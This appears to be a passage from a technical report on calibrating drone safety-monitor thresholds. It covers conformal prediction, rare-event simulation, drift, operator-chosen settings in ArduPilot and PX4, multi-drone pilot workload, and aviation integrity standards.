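Testing the parts of the problem separately is easier. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 0.8% of dangerous situations, a developer needs to test it on about 375 of them and see no misses. (The figure of 124 above was lower because that guarantee on the miss rate held only on average.) If dangerous situations arise once per 1,000 flight hours, the drones would have to fly 375,000 hours to encounter that many by chance, so most of the situations will have to come from a simulator.

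### Controlling other kinds of loss

A count of misses treats an alarm one second too late the same as no alarm. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, lets the developer assign each flight a loss instead. For a dangerous flight, the loss could be the share of obstacles that the monitor missed. It could also depend on when the alarm came, with 0 for a timely alarm, 0.5 for one that left time only to slow down, and 1 for no alarm.

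Let B be the largest possible loss and R(t) the average loss on n reference flights at threshold t. To keep the expected loss on a new flight at or below α, the developer chooses the highest threshold for which:

R(t) ≤ α − (B − α)/n

With 199 dangerous flights, a maximum loss of 1 and an α of 5%, the right-hand side is 4.5%. The developer lowers the threshold until the average loss on the reference flights is no more than that.

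As before, the flights must be exchangeable. The loss must also never increase when the threshold falls. A loss that counts only missed obstacles meets this condition, but one that also counts false alarms does not, because a lower threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. A developer can use the method to control misses, then measure false alarms separately. The limit applies to the average loss, so a 5% loss could mean that every flight misses a few obstacles or that one flight in 20 misses all of them.

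### Changing conditions

Service flights often differ from reference flights. If no event's probability differs between the two by more than d, the false-alarm rate is at most α + d, so a difference of 5 percentage points could raise an expected 1% rate to 6%. But developers rarely know d. Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a more general limit of this kind in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* and note that it cannot be computed in practice.

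Several variants of conformal prediction relax the requirement that conditions stay the same, but each needs something else in return:

| Variant | What it controls | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reference flights | False-alarm rate for a new mix of conditions | The new mix, and unchanged behaviour within each condition |
| Threshold that varies during the flight | Share of safe flights with any false alarm | Exchangeable flights whose phases occur at similar times |
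| Threshold that adapts after each result | Long-run average false-alarm rate | Prompt feedback on whether each alarm was false |

For example, if dusk flights make up 5% of the reference set but will make up 20% of flights in service, the developer can give each dusk flight four times its normal weight in the ranking. This doesn't help if a condition, such as snow, is missing from the reference set, because there are no flights to weight.

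A threshold that varies during the flight suits a score that is normally high at certain times, such as just after take-off. In the robot-arm study, the researchers calculated the average score at each moment of a run, then added a margin wide enough to contain nearly all successful runs from start to finish. They also tried setting a separate limit for each moment without considering the run as a whole, which made the monitor more sensitive but caused more false alarms.

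An adapting threshold needs no assumption about how conditions change. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, it might rise by 99 small steps after each false alarm and fall by one step after each safe flight without an alarm. These movements balance when one safe flight in 100 raises a false alarm. But Kim and Kim point out that a drone doesn't learn its true errors during a single flight. An operator could instead adjust the threshold between flights, after reviewing the alarms.

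### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce dangerous flights at little expense, but plain simulation is too slow for estimating the probability of very rare ones. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of about 1 in 10^r with an error of 10% takes 10^(r+2) runs. A crash probability of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take ten million simulated flights, or 19 years on one processor if each flight took a minute to compute.

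Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated flights needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose strong gusts occur on 0.1% of real flights and cause a crash on 2% of those. The probability of such a crash is 1 in 50,000, and plain simulation would need about five million flights to estimate it well. If the developer instead simulates 10,000 flights and puts gusts in half of them, about 100 will crash. Gusts are 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The estimate is therefore 0.2 crashes in 10,000 flights, or 1 in 50,000.

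The method works only if the simulated conditions include every type of failure, a requirement that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally. In practice, they must also include each type often enough to detect it. If one calm flight in 100,000 also ended in a crash, the 5,000 calm flights in the example would probably include no crashes, and the developer would underestimate the total by a third. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) tries to reduce this risk by using a neural network to search for failures, and one of its test problems is aircraft ground collision avoidance.

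Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of flights come within 10 metres of an obstacle, a tenth of those come within 5 metres, and so on, the event at the fifth stage has a probability of 1 in 100,000. At each stage, the developer starts new simulations from the closest approaches, so a few thousand simulated flights may be enough. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines such stages with importance sampling and reports accurate results in numerical examples for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

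Programs that only search for failures, such as the one used for the PX4 flights, do not provide these probabilities. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), such searches target individual failures and usually cover a limited part of the possible failures.

All these methods assume that the simulator is realistic and that the developer knows how common each condition is. If gusts occur on 1% of flights instead of 0.1%, the estimate in the example is too low by a factor of ten, no matter how many flights the developer simulates.

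### Target and achieved rates in recent experiments

Jang and colleagues studied aerial refuelling, in which an aircraft steers a probe into a basket that trails behind a tanker. In a flight simulator, they ranked 481 errors in the estimated position of the basket and calculated a region that should contain the true position at least 90% of the time. On a separate flight, the region contained the true position in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%. This is weak evidence, because the 790 samples come from one flight and the 481 errors come from seven. If each flight counts as one data point, the ranking rule can guarantee at most 7 in 8, or 87.5%, which is below the 90% target. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their data is not exchangeable.

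The same study tested whether using the uncertainty improves the aircraft's decisions, which few perception studies do. A controller that allowed for flight disturbances and errors in the estimated position steered the probe through the centre of the basket in 45 of 50 runs, compared with 34 for a standard controller, but it required larger steering commands.

For runway detection, Zouzou and colleagues aimed for at least 70% of the enlarged boxes to contain the whole runway, and 73.9% to 77.1% did. The rates exceeded the target partly because the researchers applied the ranking rule to each side of the box with a quarter of the allowed error, which is cautious when errors on different sides tend to occur together. The boxes became 11–16% longer and wider on average. A landing system would need a much higher rate than 70%, and therefore larger boxes. The measured rates also exclude runways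 the detector missed.

Two studies from Stanford University set limits on missed detections. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated drone that flew through a gate using its camera. One author watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. A monitor compared each new camera image with images from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 of the safe ones. For every target tested, the average rate of missed detections stayed below the target over 20 repetitions with different selections of flights. With only 30 dangerous flights, the lowest possible target was about 3%.

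*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to warnings for human test pilots. The pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, and the aircraft counts as unsafe if its sideways acceleration reaches half the strength of gravity. With 50 unsafe simulated runs in each of ten datasets, the average miss rate again stayed below the target. But a warning counted as timely if it came a quarter of a second before the failure, which might be enough for an automatic recovery function but is hardly enough for a pilot.

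In these experiments, the achieved rates were close to the target or better when the test data resembled the reference data. They fell well short in fog, where the test data differed from the reference data. None of the rates comes from a real autonomous aircraft in flight.

### Recalibration in service

A threshold can become wrong as the aircraft and its surroundings change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), another study of robot arms, lists hardware wear, sensor drift, new operator behaviour and changed surroundings as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment.

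The developer can also use the ranking argument to detect such drift. If nothing has changed, the score of each new flight is equally likely to fall in the upper or lower half of all earlier scores. The developer can start with 1 point and multiply the points by 1.5 after each score in the upper half and by 0.5 after each score in the lower half. Without drift, the expected number of points stays at 1, and the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. If drift puts 80% of scores in the upper half, the points will typically reach 100 after about 25 flights. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues suggest a test of this type, and *WATCH* (2025) develops a weighted version for monitoring AI systems in use.

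Some drift is harmless. A new camera might raise every score slightly without making the drone less safe. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests whether the error rate has risen above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. Such a test can be slow to detect a rise in missed detections. A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a month and meets one dangerous situation per 1,000 hours meets ten a month. If its miss rate rose tenfold, from 0.8% to 8%, it would still miss fewer than one a month on average.

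A developer who finds drift can collect new reference flights and apply the ranking rule again, but doing this automatically can raise the threshold as the aircraft gets worse. Suppose scratches on the camera lenses make a fleet hesitate more, raising scores by 2% a week. If the developer resets the threshold every month to keep false alarms near 1%, a threshold that began at 0.3 would be about 0.84 after a year. The alarm rate would hardly have changed, although the drones would hesitate far more than when they were new.

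*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) measured this effect in a language model answering multiple-choice questions. When the questions changed in a harmful way, a fixed threshold's miss rate rose from 12.6% to 48.6%. An adapting threshold's miss rate rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, because the system listed more possible answers to each question. The adaptation worked as intended, but someone watching only the miss rate would have seen little sign of the change.

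Leaving out every flight that raised an alarm causes the opposite problem, because each update would discard the highest 1% of normal scores and lower the threshold. After 12 monthly updates, about 12% of normal flights would raise an alarm. Someone therefore has to review the flights with alarms and return the harmless ones to the reference set.

The best protection against gradual drift is to keep checking flights against the original threshold, without letting it control the aircraft. In the scratched-lens example, more and more flights would cross the original threshold of 0.3, even while the alarm rate from the current threshold stayed at 1%. The developer should also set a limit on how far the threshold may move before someone has to find the cause, and check whether the change needs an authority's approval.

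## Letting the operator set the threshold

Drone operators already set many thresholds themselves, often on an ordinary setup page. Most apply to the system's internal uncertainty about the aircraft's position or about an object a camera has detected, so "decision uncertainty" here means that internal uncertainty. These settings don't cover uncertainty about which of two paths to take, but they show how operators might handle a threshold that did.

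### What operators set today

ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot like PX4, estimates the drone's position and motion with an extended Kalman filter (EKF), a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the filter compares its sensors and scores compass, position and velocity from 0 (very trustworthy) to 1 (very untrustworthy). For example, the position score rises if the GPS position jumps but the accelerometers measure no sudden movement. The operator sets a threshold for these scores. If any two stay above it for one second, the failsafe triggers, and a drone on an autonomous mission lands by default.

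ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List* defines the threshold as the "maximum acceptable" value of the scores, so the operator chooses the acceptable level. Scores below 0.3 are typical with good sensors, according to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, which covers an older version of the filter. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 makes the alarm come sooner, but the drone may land during an aggressive manoeuvre. Raising it towards 1.0 makes alarms rarer, but a drone with a bad compass will fly further off course before it lands. ArduPilot describes this trade-off but gives no rates of missed detections or false alarms. A value of 0 switches the failsafe off.

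Many of PX4's thresholds are in physical units, which are easier to understand. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a check on drones with two satellite receivers. By default, the check warns the pilot if the receivers disagree by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically for two seconds, but the operator can set the drone to land or return instead. The operator can also change the minimum quality of satellite data that the navigation filter accepts. By default, PX4 requires at least six satellites (a standard receiver typically finds 14) and an estimated horizontal error below 3 metres (0.8 is typical). PX4's developers call tuning the filter a compromise between accuracy and robustness, and expect some applications to need values other than the defaults.

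Distance margins are another common choice. A geofence is a virtual boundary around the permitted flight area, and the development version of PX4 lets the operator add a second boundary inside it, where the drone starts braking so that it stops before the outer one. The margin should at least equal the stopping distance, v²/2a for speed v and braking a. That gives 12.5 metres for the drone in the earlier wall example, and PX4 recommends adding more for wind and position error. The 1.5-metre obstacle margin that Khatiri and colleagues cite was based partly on the drone's size, so a larger drone would need more room, as would one flying in gusts.

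### How operators choose a value

Operators rarely publish their reasons for choosing a threshold. *Developing Modular Autonomous Capabilities for sUAS Operations* (Quigley, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early exception, a project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. After drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport in 2018, the team built a drone that could chase an intruder. A neural network looked for the other drone in camera images and gave each detection a confidence score. In testing, the software discarded detections below 25%. In live flight, the team lowered the cut-off to 20%, based on performance in the field.

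Lowering the cut-off keeps every detection that passed before and adds less certain ones. That can make sense in a chase, because losing sight of the target ends the mission and a single false detection may do little harm. If the system lost track of the target for two seconds, the drone stopped and hovered, and a pilot on the ground could take over. Errors would have different consequences in software that looks for other aircraft to avoid them, so a cut-off of 20% for chasing is a poor guide to the right one for avoiding a collision.

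The test results also show that a fixed cut-off can perform very differently from place to place. With the cut-off at 25%, the network found 82% of the target's appearances in the validation images but only 21% in the final test flight. The share of its detections that were right fell from 84% to 25%. The team thought the network had overfitted to sunny, grassy fields, and noticed that it did badly over sandy patches. For video of a live chase the same month, they report that 75% of detections were right and that the system found the target in 44% of cases. An operator who judged the cut-off from one flight could therefore easily be misled, and a small change to the cut-off would not make up for the network's weakness over sand.

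PX4's instructions for one of its failure detectors describe a better method. This one detects a failed forward-thrust motor on aircraft that can both hover and fly on wings. The operator first stops the motor deliberately at a safe height and checks that the alarm triggers. Then the operator checks logs of normal flights, including flights in the strongest wind the aircraft will meet, to confirm that the alarm conditions never last nearly long enough to trigger it. This tests for both missed detections and false alarms on the operator's own aircraft, although a few flights cannot show that either is rare.

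Some operators are unsure what their settings do. In a forum thread titled *Is it possible to disable the EKF failsafe with setting FS_EKF_THRESH*, a user asked whether a value of 0 also switches off the failsafe on ground vehicles, because only the drone instructions mention it. In another thread, *Failsafe options for EK2 or GPS failure*, a user who had flown with ArduPilot for five years and was learning PX4 asked which settings control what the aircraft does when navigation fails. Someone replied that a recent version of the software had removed a related setting.

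### A rule for weighing the costs

An operator who knows the probability of an accident can calculate when to intervene. Let p be the probability of an accident if the drone continues, C the cost of intervening and L the loss that intervening would avoid. Continuing has an expected loss of pL, so the operator should intervene when:

p > C / L

Suppose an early landing costs €50 in staff time and delay, and an accident would destroy a drone worth €20,000. The operator should land when the probability of an accident exceeds 50/20,000, or 0.25%. If the accident would also do €80,000 of harm to other people, the loss is €100,000 and the threshold falls to 0.05%.

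With other invented but plausible figures, the same rule gives very different thresholds:

| Flight | Cost of landing early | Loss avoided | Land when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey over empty farmland | €50 | €20,000 | 0.25% |
| Survey beside a busy road | €50 | €100,000 | 0.05% |
| Urgent blood delivery over farmland | €1,000 | €20,000 | 5% |
| Survey over a lake | €20,000 | €20,000 | 100% |

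Landing in the lake would destroy the drone anyway, so the operator should choose a different response, such as flying back to shore. These differences are the best argument for letting the operator set the threshold, because only the operator knows each flight's cargo and route and can adjust the threshold to suit them.

The cost of intervening should include the cost of any accidents the intervention causes. An unplanned landing beside a busy road might cost far more than €50 on average, because it will occasionally cause an accident. The intervention may also fail. If landing prevents only 80% of the losses over farmland, it avoids an average loss of €16,000 instead of €20,000, and the threshold rises from 0.25% to 0.31%.

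The rule requires a probability, but most scores aren't probabilities. An ArduPilot score of 0.8, for example, does not mean an 80% chance of an accident. To use the rule, someone has to group past flights by score and calculate each group's accident rate. By the rule of three, it takes about 1,200 flights without an accident to be 95% confident that p is below 0.25% at a given score, and about 6,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.05%. A small operator with 500 flights doesn't have enough data to distinguish between these two levels of risk. A developer can pool data from many operators, so the developer usually has to supply the probabilities, even where the operator chooses the costs.

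### Who bears the rest of the loss

In the roadside example, an operator who ignores the €80,000 of harm to others will use a threshold of 0.25% instead of 0.05%. If p is 0.2%, the operator's own expected loss from continuing is €40, which is less than the €50 cost of landing, so the drone flies on. The total expected loss, including harm to others, is €200, so the drone should have landed.

A law that made operators pay for all the harm they cause would make the two thresholds match, as long as victims could prove the cause and the operator could afford to pay. Insurance covers what the operator can't pay, but it weakens the incentive unless the premium depends on the operator's threshold. A stricter threshold isn't always better for other people, though. When a drone carries urgent blood, the patient may bear most of the harm from an early landing.

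Commercial pressure also works against strict settings, because operators see false alarms every week and accidents hardly ever. Suppose that raising a threshold avoids 150 unnecessary landings a year, which saves €7,500, but increases the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 12%. Expected accident losses rise by €2,000 a year for the operator and €8,000 for other people. The change does more harm than good overall, but the operator gains €5,500 a year on average. The chance of a year without an accident is still 88%, so the change will probably look like a success at first.

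Letting operators set the threshold also makes aircraft hard to compare. If one operator flies a model with a threshold of 0.6 and another uses 1.0, a difference in their accident records may come from the threshold, the routes or the pilots. To judge the design, an authority would need to know the threshold on every flight, which is one reason to prefer a common level.

### One pilot and many drones

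The number of drones each pilot supervises also limits how strict the threshold can be. US rules normally allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time, but the FAA grants waivers. Percepto (2023), an inspection company, announced a waiver that lets one pilot operate up to 30 of its drones. AVweb's *FAA Approves Inspection Drone Swarms* describes them as autonomous aircraft that inspect sites such as pipelines and power lines out of the pilot's sight. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has a waiver for six, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six*. The FAA has also granted such waivers to the delivery companies Wing (*Certificate of Waiver*, 2025) and Manna (*Certificate of Waiver and Authorization*, 2026).

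No general US limit is likely to replace these individual decisions soon. Under Part 108, the proposed US rules for drones that fly out of the pilot's sight, the FAA would assess case by case any plans to fly several drones, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. How many drones one person can handle depends on how often the drones need attention, so a waiver for 30 drones doesn't mean that one person can handle 30 with any monitor.

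If N drones each raise f false alarms per flight hour, and each alarm takes the pilot t hours to check, the share of the pilot's time that false alarms take up is:

ρ = N × f × t

Suppose each drone raises a false alarm every two flight hours and the pilot needs two minutes to check it. If the alarms arrive independently and the pilot deals with them in order, standard queueing theory gives these results:

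| Drones | False alarms per hour | Pilot's time taken up | Average wait for a new alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 10% | 7 seconds |
| 30 | 15 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 54 | 27 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 60 | 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

In the wall example, a drone whose pilot took five seconds to react needed its alarm 72.5 metres from the wall. If the pilot took seven seconds longer, the distance would rise to 142.5 metres, and if the pilot took a minute longer, to 672.5 metres. So when one pilot supervises many drones, each aircraft has to make the first response itself. By default, after most failsafes trigger, PX4 holds position for a set time and then carries out the chosen action, which lets the pilot overrule the action without making the drone depend on the pilot.

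The averages are also too optimistic when the alarms have a common cause. If low sun dazzles all 30 cameras within the same minute, the pilot needs an hour to check every drone, and the last one waits 58 minutes. Most small multicopters can't hover that long.

After many false alarms, people also tend to check the next alarm more slowly or dismiss it. This alarm fatigue can make a stricter threshold less safe. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold and cuts the share of dangerous situations that the monitor misses from 3% to 1%. If the extra false alarms lead the pilot to dismiss 6% of correct alarms instead of 1%, the share of dangerous situations that nobody acts on rises from about 4% to about 7%.

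These percentages are invented, but real ones would have to meet a strict limit. In the earlier worked example, a recovery function that failed after 1% of correct alarms used up the whole accident allowance. If recovery depended on the pilot, dismissing 1% of correct alarms would have the same effect. A developer should therefore measure how pilots respond when they supervise the planned number of drones and real danger is as rare as expected in service. In a short simulator session full of emergencies, pilots have little chance to lose trust in the alarm.

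Operators can reduce the burden by making some responses silent. In PX4, they can set a drone to hold position without an alarming message when a pilot steering it by hand loses contact with it. PX4's developers suggest this option for operators who fly several drones from one ground station. If the drone can't hold position, the normal failsafe takes over. Silence suits a response that is both routine and safe. It would be a poor choice for a drone that keeps hesitating at the same building, because nobody would learn about the problem. Operators can instead have such events logged for review after the flight.

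### An approved range

As a compromise between a fixed threshold and a free choice, the operator could adjust the threshold within a range that the developer has justified and an authority has accepted. Autopilots already have informal versions of this. The *full parameter list* for ArduPilot's underwater vehicles labels a navigation threshold of 0.6 as strict, 0.8 as the default and 1.0 as relaxed. PX4's *Parameter Reference* for an older release limits one sensor-rejection threshold to between 1 and 5 standard deviations. These labels and limits help users avoid extreme values, but users can't learn from them how many dangerous situations would go undetected at each value.

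The developer can calculate the two ends of a range from test results. Suppose a drone holds position by itself after an alarm and the pilot only decides what it does next. The monitor may miss at most 0.8% of dangerous situations, as in the earlier example, and false alarms may take up at most 10% of the pilot's time, at two minutes each. The tests give these invented results:

| Threshold | Dangerous situations missed | False alarms per 100 flight hours | Most drones per pilot |
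|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 20 | 15 |
| 0.35 | 0.4% | 10 | 30 |
| 0.40 | 0.8% | 5 | 60 |
| 0.45 | 2.0% | 2 | 150 |

The limit on misses rules out 0.45, so the maximum is 0.40 for everyone. The minimum depends on the number of drones. A pilot with 15 drones may use any value from 0.30 to 0.40, and a pilot with 30 may use 0.35 to 0.40. With more than 60 drones, no value meets both limits, and the operator needs another pilot or a better monitor. The developer could also set a lower maximum for flights over crowded places.

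Whoever approves the range of thresholds should assume that every operator will choose the most permissive value, because commercial pressure favors it. If the aircraft is acceptably safe only when most operators choose values near the middle, the range is too wide. The range must also exclude the value that switches the monitor off.

Operators can easily get around an approved range that limits only the threshold. An ArduPilot operator can keep the threshold at a strict 0.6 but set the response to report only. PX4 operators can disable many failsafes or lengthen the delay before some of them act. The approved range therefore has to cover the response and the delay as well as the threshold. The software should reject combinations of settings outside that range, which current autopilots don't always do. PX4, for example, doesn't check whether the margin for the inner geofence leaves any room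 to fly.

The setup page should also show the expected effect of changing the threshold. A message such as "this setting is expected to miss twice as many dangerous situations and halve the false alarms" would give operators insight into the score that they usually lack. The software should record who changed the threshold, when and why, so that investigators can find the setting in force during an accident and an authority can compare operators who chose different values.

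### Who answers for a bad setting

Current US waivers make one person responsible for the whole operation. Under a 2026 waiver for flying several drones, a named "Responsible Person" answers to the FAA for safe conduct, and the FAA can cancel the waiver for any breach of its terms. In larger operations, the proposed Part 108 would divide the work between an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would watch the aircraft and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. The supervisor would be the natural person to approve a threshold, since a coordinator on shift may have no power to change it.

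Some bad settings begin with the developer, so naming a responsible operator doesn't settle every case. PX4 can estimate whether the battery has enough energy left to fly home and turn the drone back in time. For batteries that PX4 measures itself, this function needs the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. If the operator forgets to enter it, the function never triggers and gives no warning, leaving only a simpler check on the battery level. Although the operator left out the value, the developer chose a design that hides the mistake. Updates create a similar problem when they remove a setting or change what a score means, since an operator who has done nothing wrong may then be flying with an unsuitable threshold.

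A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party controls. The developer should be responsible for the approved range, for the error rates shown beside each value and for telling operators when an update changes them. The operator should be responsible for choosing a value in the range that suits the route and the number of drones, and for flying only in conditions that the developer tested. An operator who gets around the limits should be responsible for the result. If an accident happens at a permitted value in permitted conditions, investigators should first check whether the range was too wide.

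This division needs reports from service, and the reporting rules can affect how operators set the threshold. The proposed Part 108 would require operators to report unplanned and precautionary landings, which would help an authority find monitors that give too many false alarms. But if the authority counted every reported landing against the operator, the operator could most easily improve its record by raising the threshold. The authority would do better to consider the landings together with the threshold in force and the dangerous situations in which the monitor gave no alarm.

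## Fixing the acceptable level in a standard or regulation

An approved range for one drone's threshold rests on one developer's test results, so an authority has to judge each design separately. A standard or regulation could set a common level instead, in one of three ways:

- A score limit would fix the highest uncertainty score at which any aircraft may carry on, such as 0.3.
- A failure limit would fix the highest rate of missed detections or accidents, and leave the score and threshold to the developer.
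- A common test would fix the definitions and the method of measurement, and leave the applicant to propose the number.

Decision uncertainty can mean internal doubt or visible inconsistency here, since a rule could cover either.

### Why a score limit does not transfer

Suppose two drones have scores that run from 0 to 1. Drone A's score measures how much its commands waver, and drone B's is the estimated probability that the path ahead is blocked. Tests give these invented results:

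| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations missed at a threshold of 0.3 | 20% | 1% |
| Safe flights with a false alarm at a threshold of 0.3 | 2% | 60% |
| Threshold at which the monitor misses 5% | 0.12 | 0.45 |

If a regulation set the uncertainty limit at 0.3 for both drones, drone A would miss 20 times as many dangerous situations as drone B, and drone B would interrupt most of its deliveries unnecessarily. A failure limit of 5% would hold both drones to the same standard, although their uncertainty thresholds would differ by a factor of nearly four.

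A developer could also get around a score limit without changing how the drone flies. If drone A reported the square of its score, a value of 0.5 would become 0.25 and pass the limit of 0.3. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order, so the monitor would distinguish danger from safety just as well, but the limit would now allow original scores up to about 0.55.

A common limit on an uncertainty score makes sense only if the score measures the same thing on every aircraft. Satellite navigation met this condition by expressing position uncertainty in metres.

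### Protection levels in satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver cannot measure its position error, because its true position is unknown. It can calculate a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a tiny, stated probability. The receiver compares this with the alert limit, the largest error allowed for the operation. If the protection level is larger, the aircraft may not use satellite guidance for that operation.

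The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, sets the alert limits along with two other quantities. The integrity risk is the probability that the position is out of tolerance and the user gets no timely warning. The time to alert, as Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, in *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, define it, is the longest allowed delay between the error going out of tolerance and the alarm reaching the user. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, list the values for systems in which ground stations check the satellites and broadcast corrections. They include:

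| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, least strict | 7.4 km | None | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type I | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10–15 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

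The method is the same for an ocean crossing and a landing in cloud. The alert limit changes most, because a one-kilometre error is harmless over the ocean but fatal near a runway.

The vertical protection level is:

VPL = K × √(Σ_i S_i² σ_i²)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of the error in the measured distance to satellite i, and S_i is how far one metre of that error moves the calculated height. K scales the result to meet the required probability. If the errors follow a bell curve, a K of 5.33 leaves a one-in-ten-million chance of a larger error.

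A study panel for the FAA, writing in about 2010, set requirements for an approach that guides the aircraft down to 200 feet above the ground. They were a vertical alert limit of 35 metres, a time to alert of 6 seconds and a vertical integrity risk of one in ten million per approach. If every σ_i is 2.5 metres and the squares of the S_i add up to 4, the height error has a standard deviation of 5 metres and the protection level is 26.7 metres. This is below the alert limit, so the approach can continue. If the receiver loses a satellite and the squares now add up to 8, the standard deviation rises to 7.1 metres and the protection level to 37.7 metres. This is above the limit, so the receiver must withdraw the guidance, even if the true error is only 2 metres.

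This formula covers ordinary noise. For faults, Roturier and colleagues divide the integrity requirement by the probability of a fault to get the share of faults a monitor may miss. This is the earlier formula for m, assuming the recovery function never fails. Large GPS faults had historically begun about once per 100,000 hours on each satellite, according to the FAA panel. With ten satellites in view, the chance of a new fault during a 150-second approach would be about one in 240,000. To keep the risk from these faults below one in ten million, a monitor could miss at most 2.4% of them.

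These three numbers were not enough, because operational trials showed that vertical errors above 15 metres could bring an aircraft to its decision height too close to the runway, where the crew might attempt a steep descent. The FAA therefore required the monitor to detect a fault at least half the time when the fault causes an error of that size. The panel also assumed limits on false alerts (four per million 15-second intervals) and on everyday accuracy (4 metres, 95% of the time). A standard for decision uncertainty would probably need several numbers too, since a low rate of missed detections does not ensure few false alarms or timely warnings.

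### How much the satellite experts agreed on

ICAO's experts had a common quantity, position error in metres, and could observe it because the true position of a receiver at a surveyed point is known. They also had to agree on how many separate chances of failure an approach contains. They assumed that errors become independent after 360 seconds, so a 150-second approach counts as one chance and an hour of cruising as ten. Developers of drone monitors have no such convention, and could treat 20 images of the same wall as one observation or as 20.

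The experts did not agree on a complete error model. Real errors may have fatter tails than a bell curve or a nonzero average. The first idea was to replace each error distribution with a wider bell curve and assume that the total would also be safe. Further study showed that this could fail unless every original distribution was symmetrical with a single peak, which nobody could guarantee for every system. At a meeting in Seattle in June 2000, the group left each system's designer to find a method for setting the variances and prove that it met the integrity requirement. The most precise of these standards therefore combines a score limit with a failure limit but leaves part of the error model to the applicant.

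An article in GPS World explains that these aviation systems must meet the integrity requirement even in the worst foreseeable combination of circumstances, not just on average, which makes them very conservative. The monitor in the earlier example, which missed 0.79% of dangerous situations on average but 7% at dusk, would fail under such a rule.

### Required navigation performance

Required navigation performance (RNP) extends the idea from the receiver to the whole aircraft, including how well the pilot or autopilot steers. To meet the accuracy requirement on an RNP 0.3 approach, the aircraft must stay within 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) of its intended path for 95% of the flight time. For containment, the chance of straying more than twice that distance without an alert must be no higher than one in 100,000 per flight hour. Manufacturers can choose the sensors and software they use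 to meet these requirements.

An outside observer can measure such an error, as they can visible inconsistency, but only if the intended path is known to everyone. This limits RNP as a model for drones that waver. A drone that finds its own way between two buildings has no published path to measure from. If it swings left and then right, either route may have been sound, and neither swing is an error under RNP.

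### Risk ratios for detect-and-avoid systems

A detect-and-avoid system finds other aircraft and steers the drone away from them. Its standards judge the outcome and not the path, using the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near miss with the system) / P(near miss without it)

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of a near miss in crewed aviation as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 0.30 means that for every 100 near misses that would have happened without the system, 30 happen with it, including any that the avoidance manoeuvre causes.

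According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), ICAO requires a ratio of at most 0.18 when the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system and at most 0.04 when it does. For small drones, ASTM set a limit of 0.18 against cooperative aircraft, which broadcast their position. The 2020 edition of ASTM's standard sets a limit of 0.30 against crewed aircraft without ADS-B, the equipment usually used for this broadcasting.

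Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, checked the figure of 0.30 against human pilots. They simulated pairs of crewed aircraft whose pilots looked out for each other in the minimum visibility for visual flight, and got ratios from 0.004 to 0.24. At first sight the pilots did better than the drone standard requires. But a small drone is a smaller target, so fewer of its near misses end in a collision:

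| | Two crewed aircraft | Small drone and crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.004–0.24 | 0.30 |
| Chance that a near miss is a collision | 0.025 | 0.0006–0.001 |
| Product | 0.0001–0.006 | 0.00018–0.0003 |

Underhill and colleagues concluded that the drone standard is at least as safe as current practice. That is true over most of the range, but the most vigilant simulated pilots did slightly better than the drone. The conclusion therefore relies partly on the researchers' belief, based on earlier studies, that their model overestimates human pilots.

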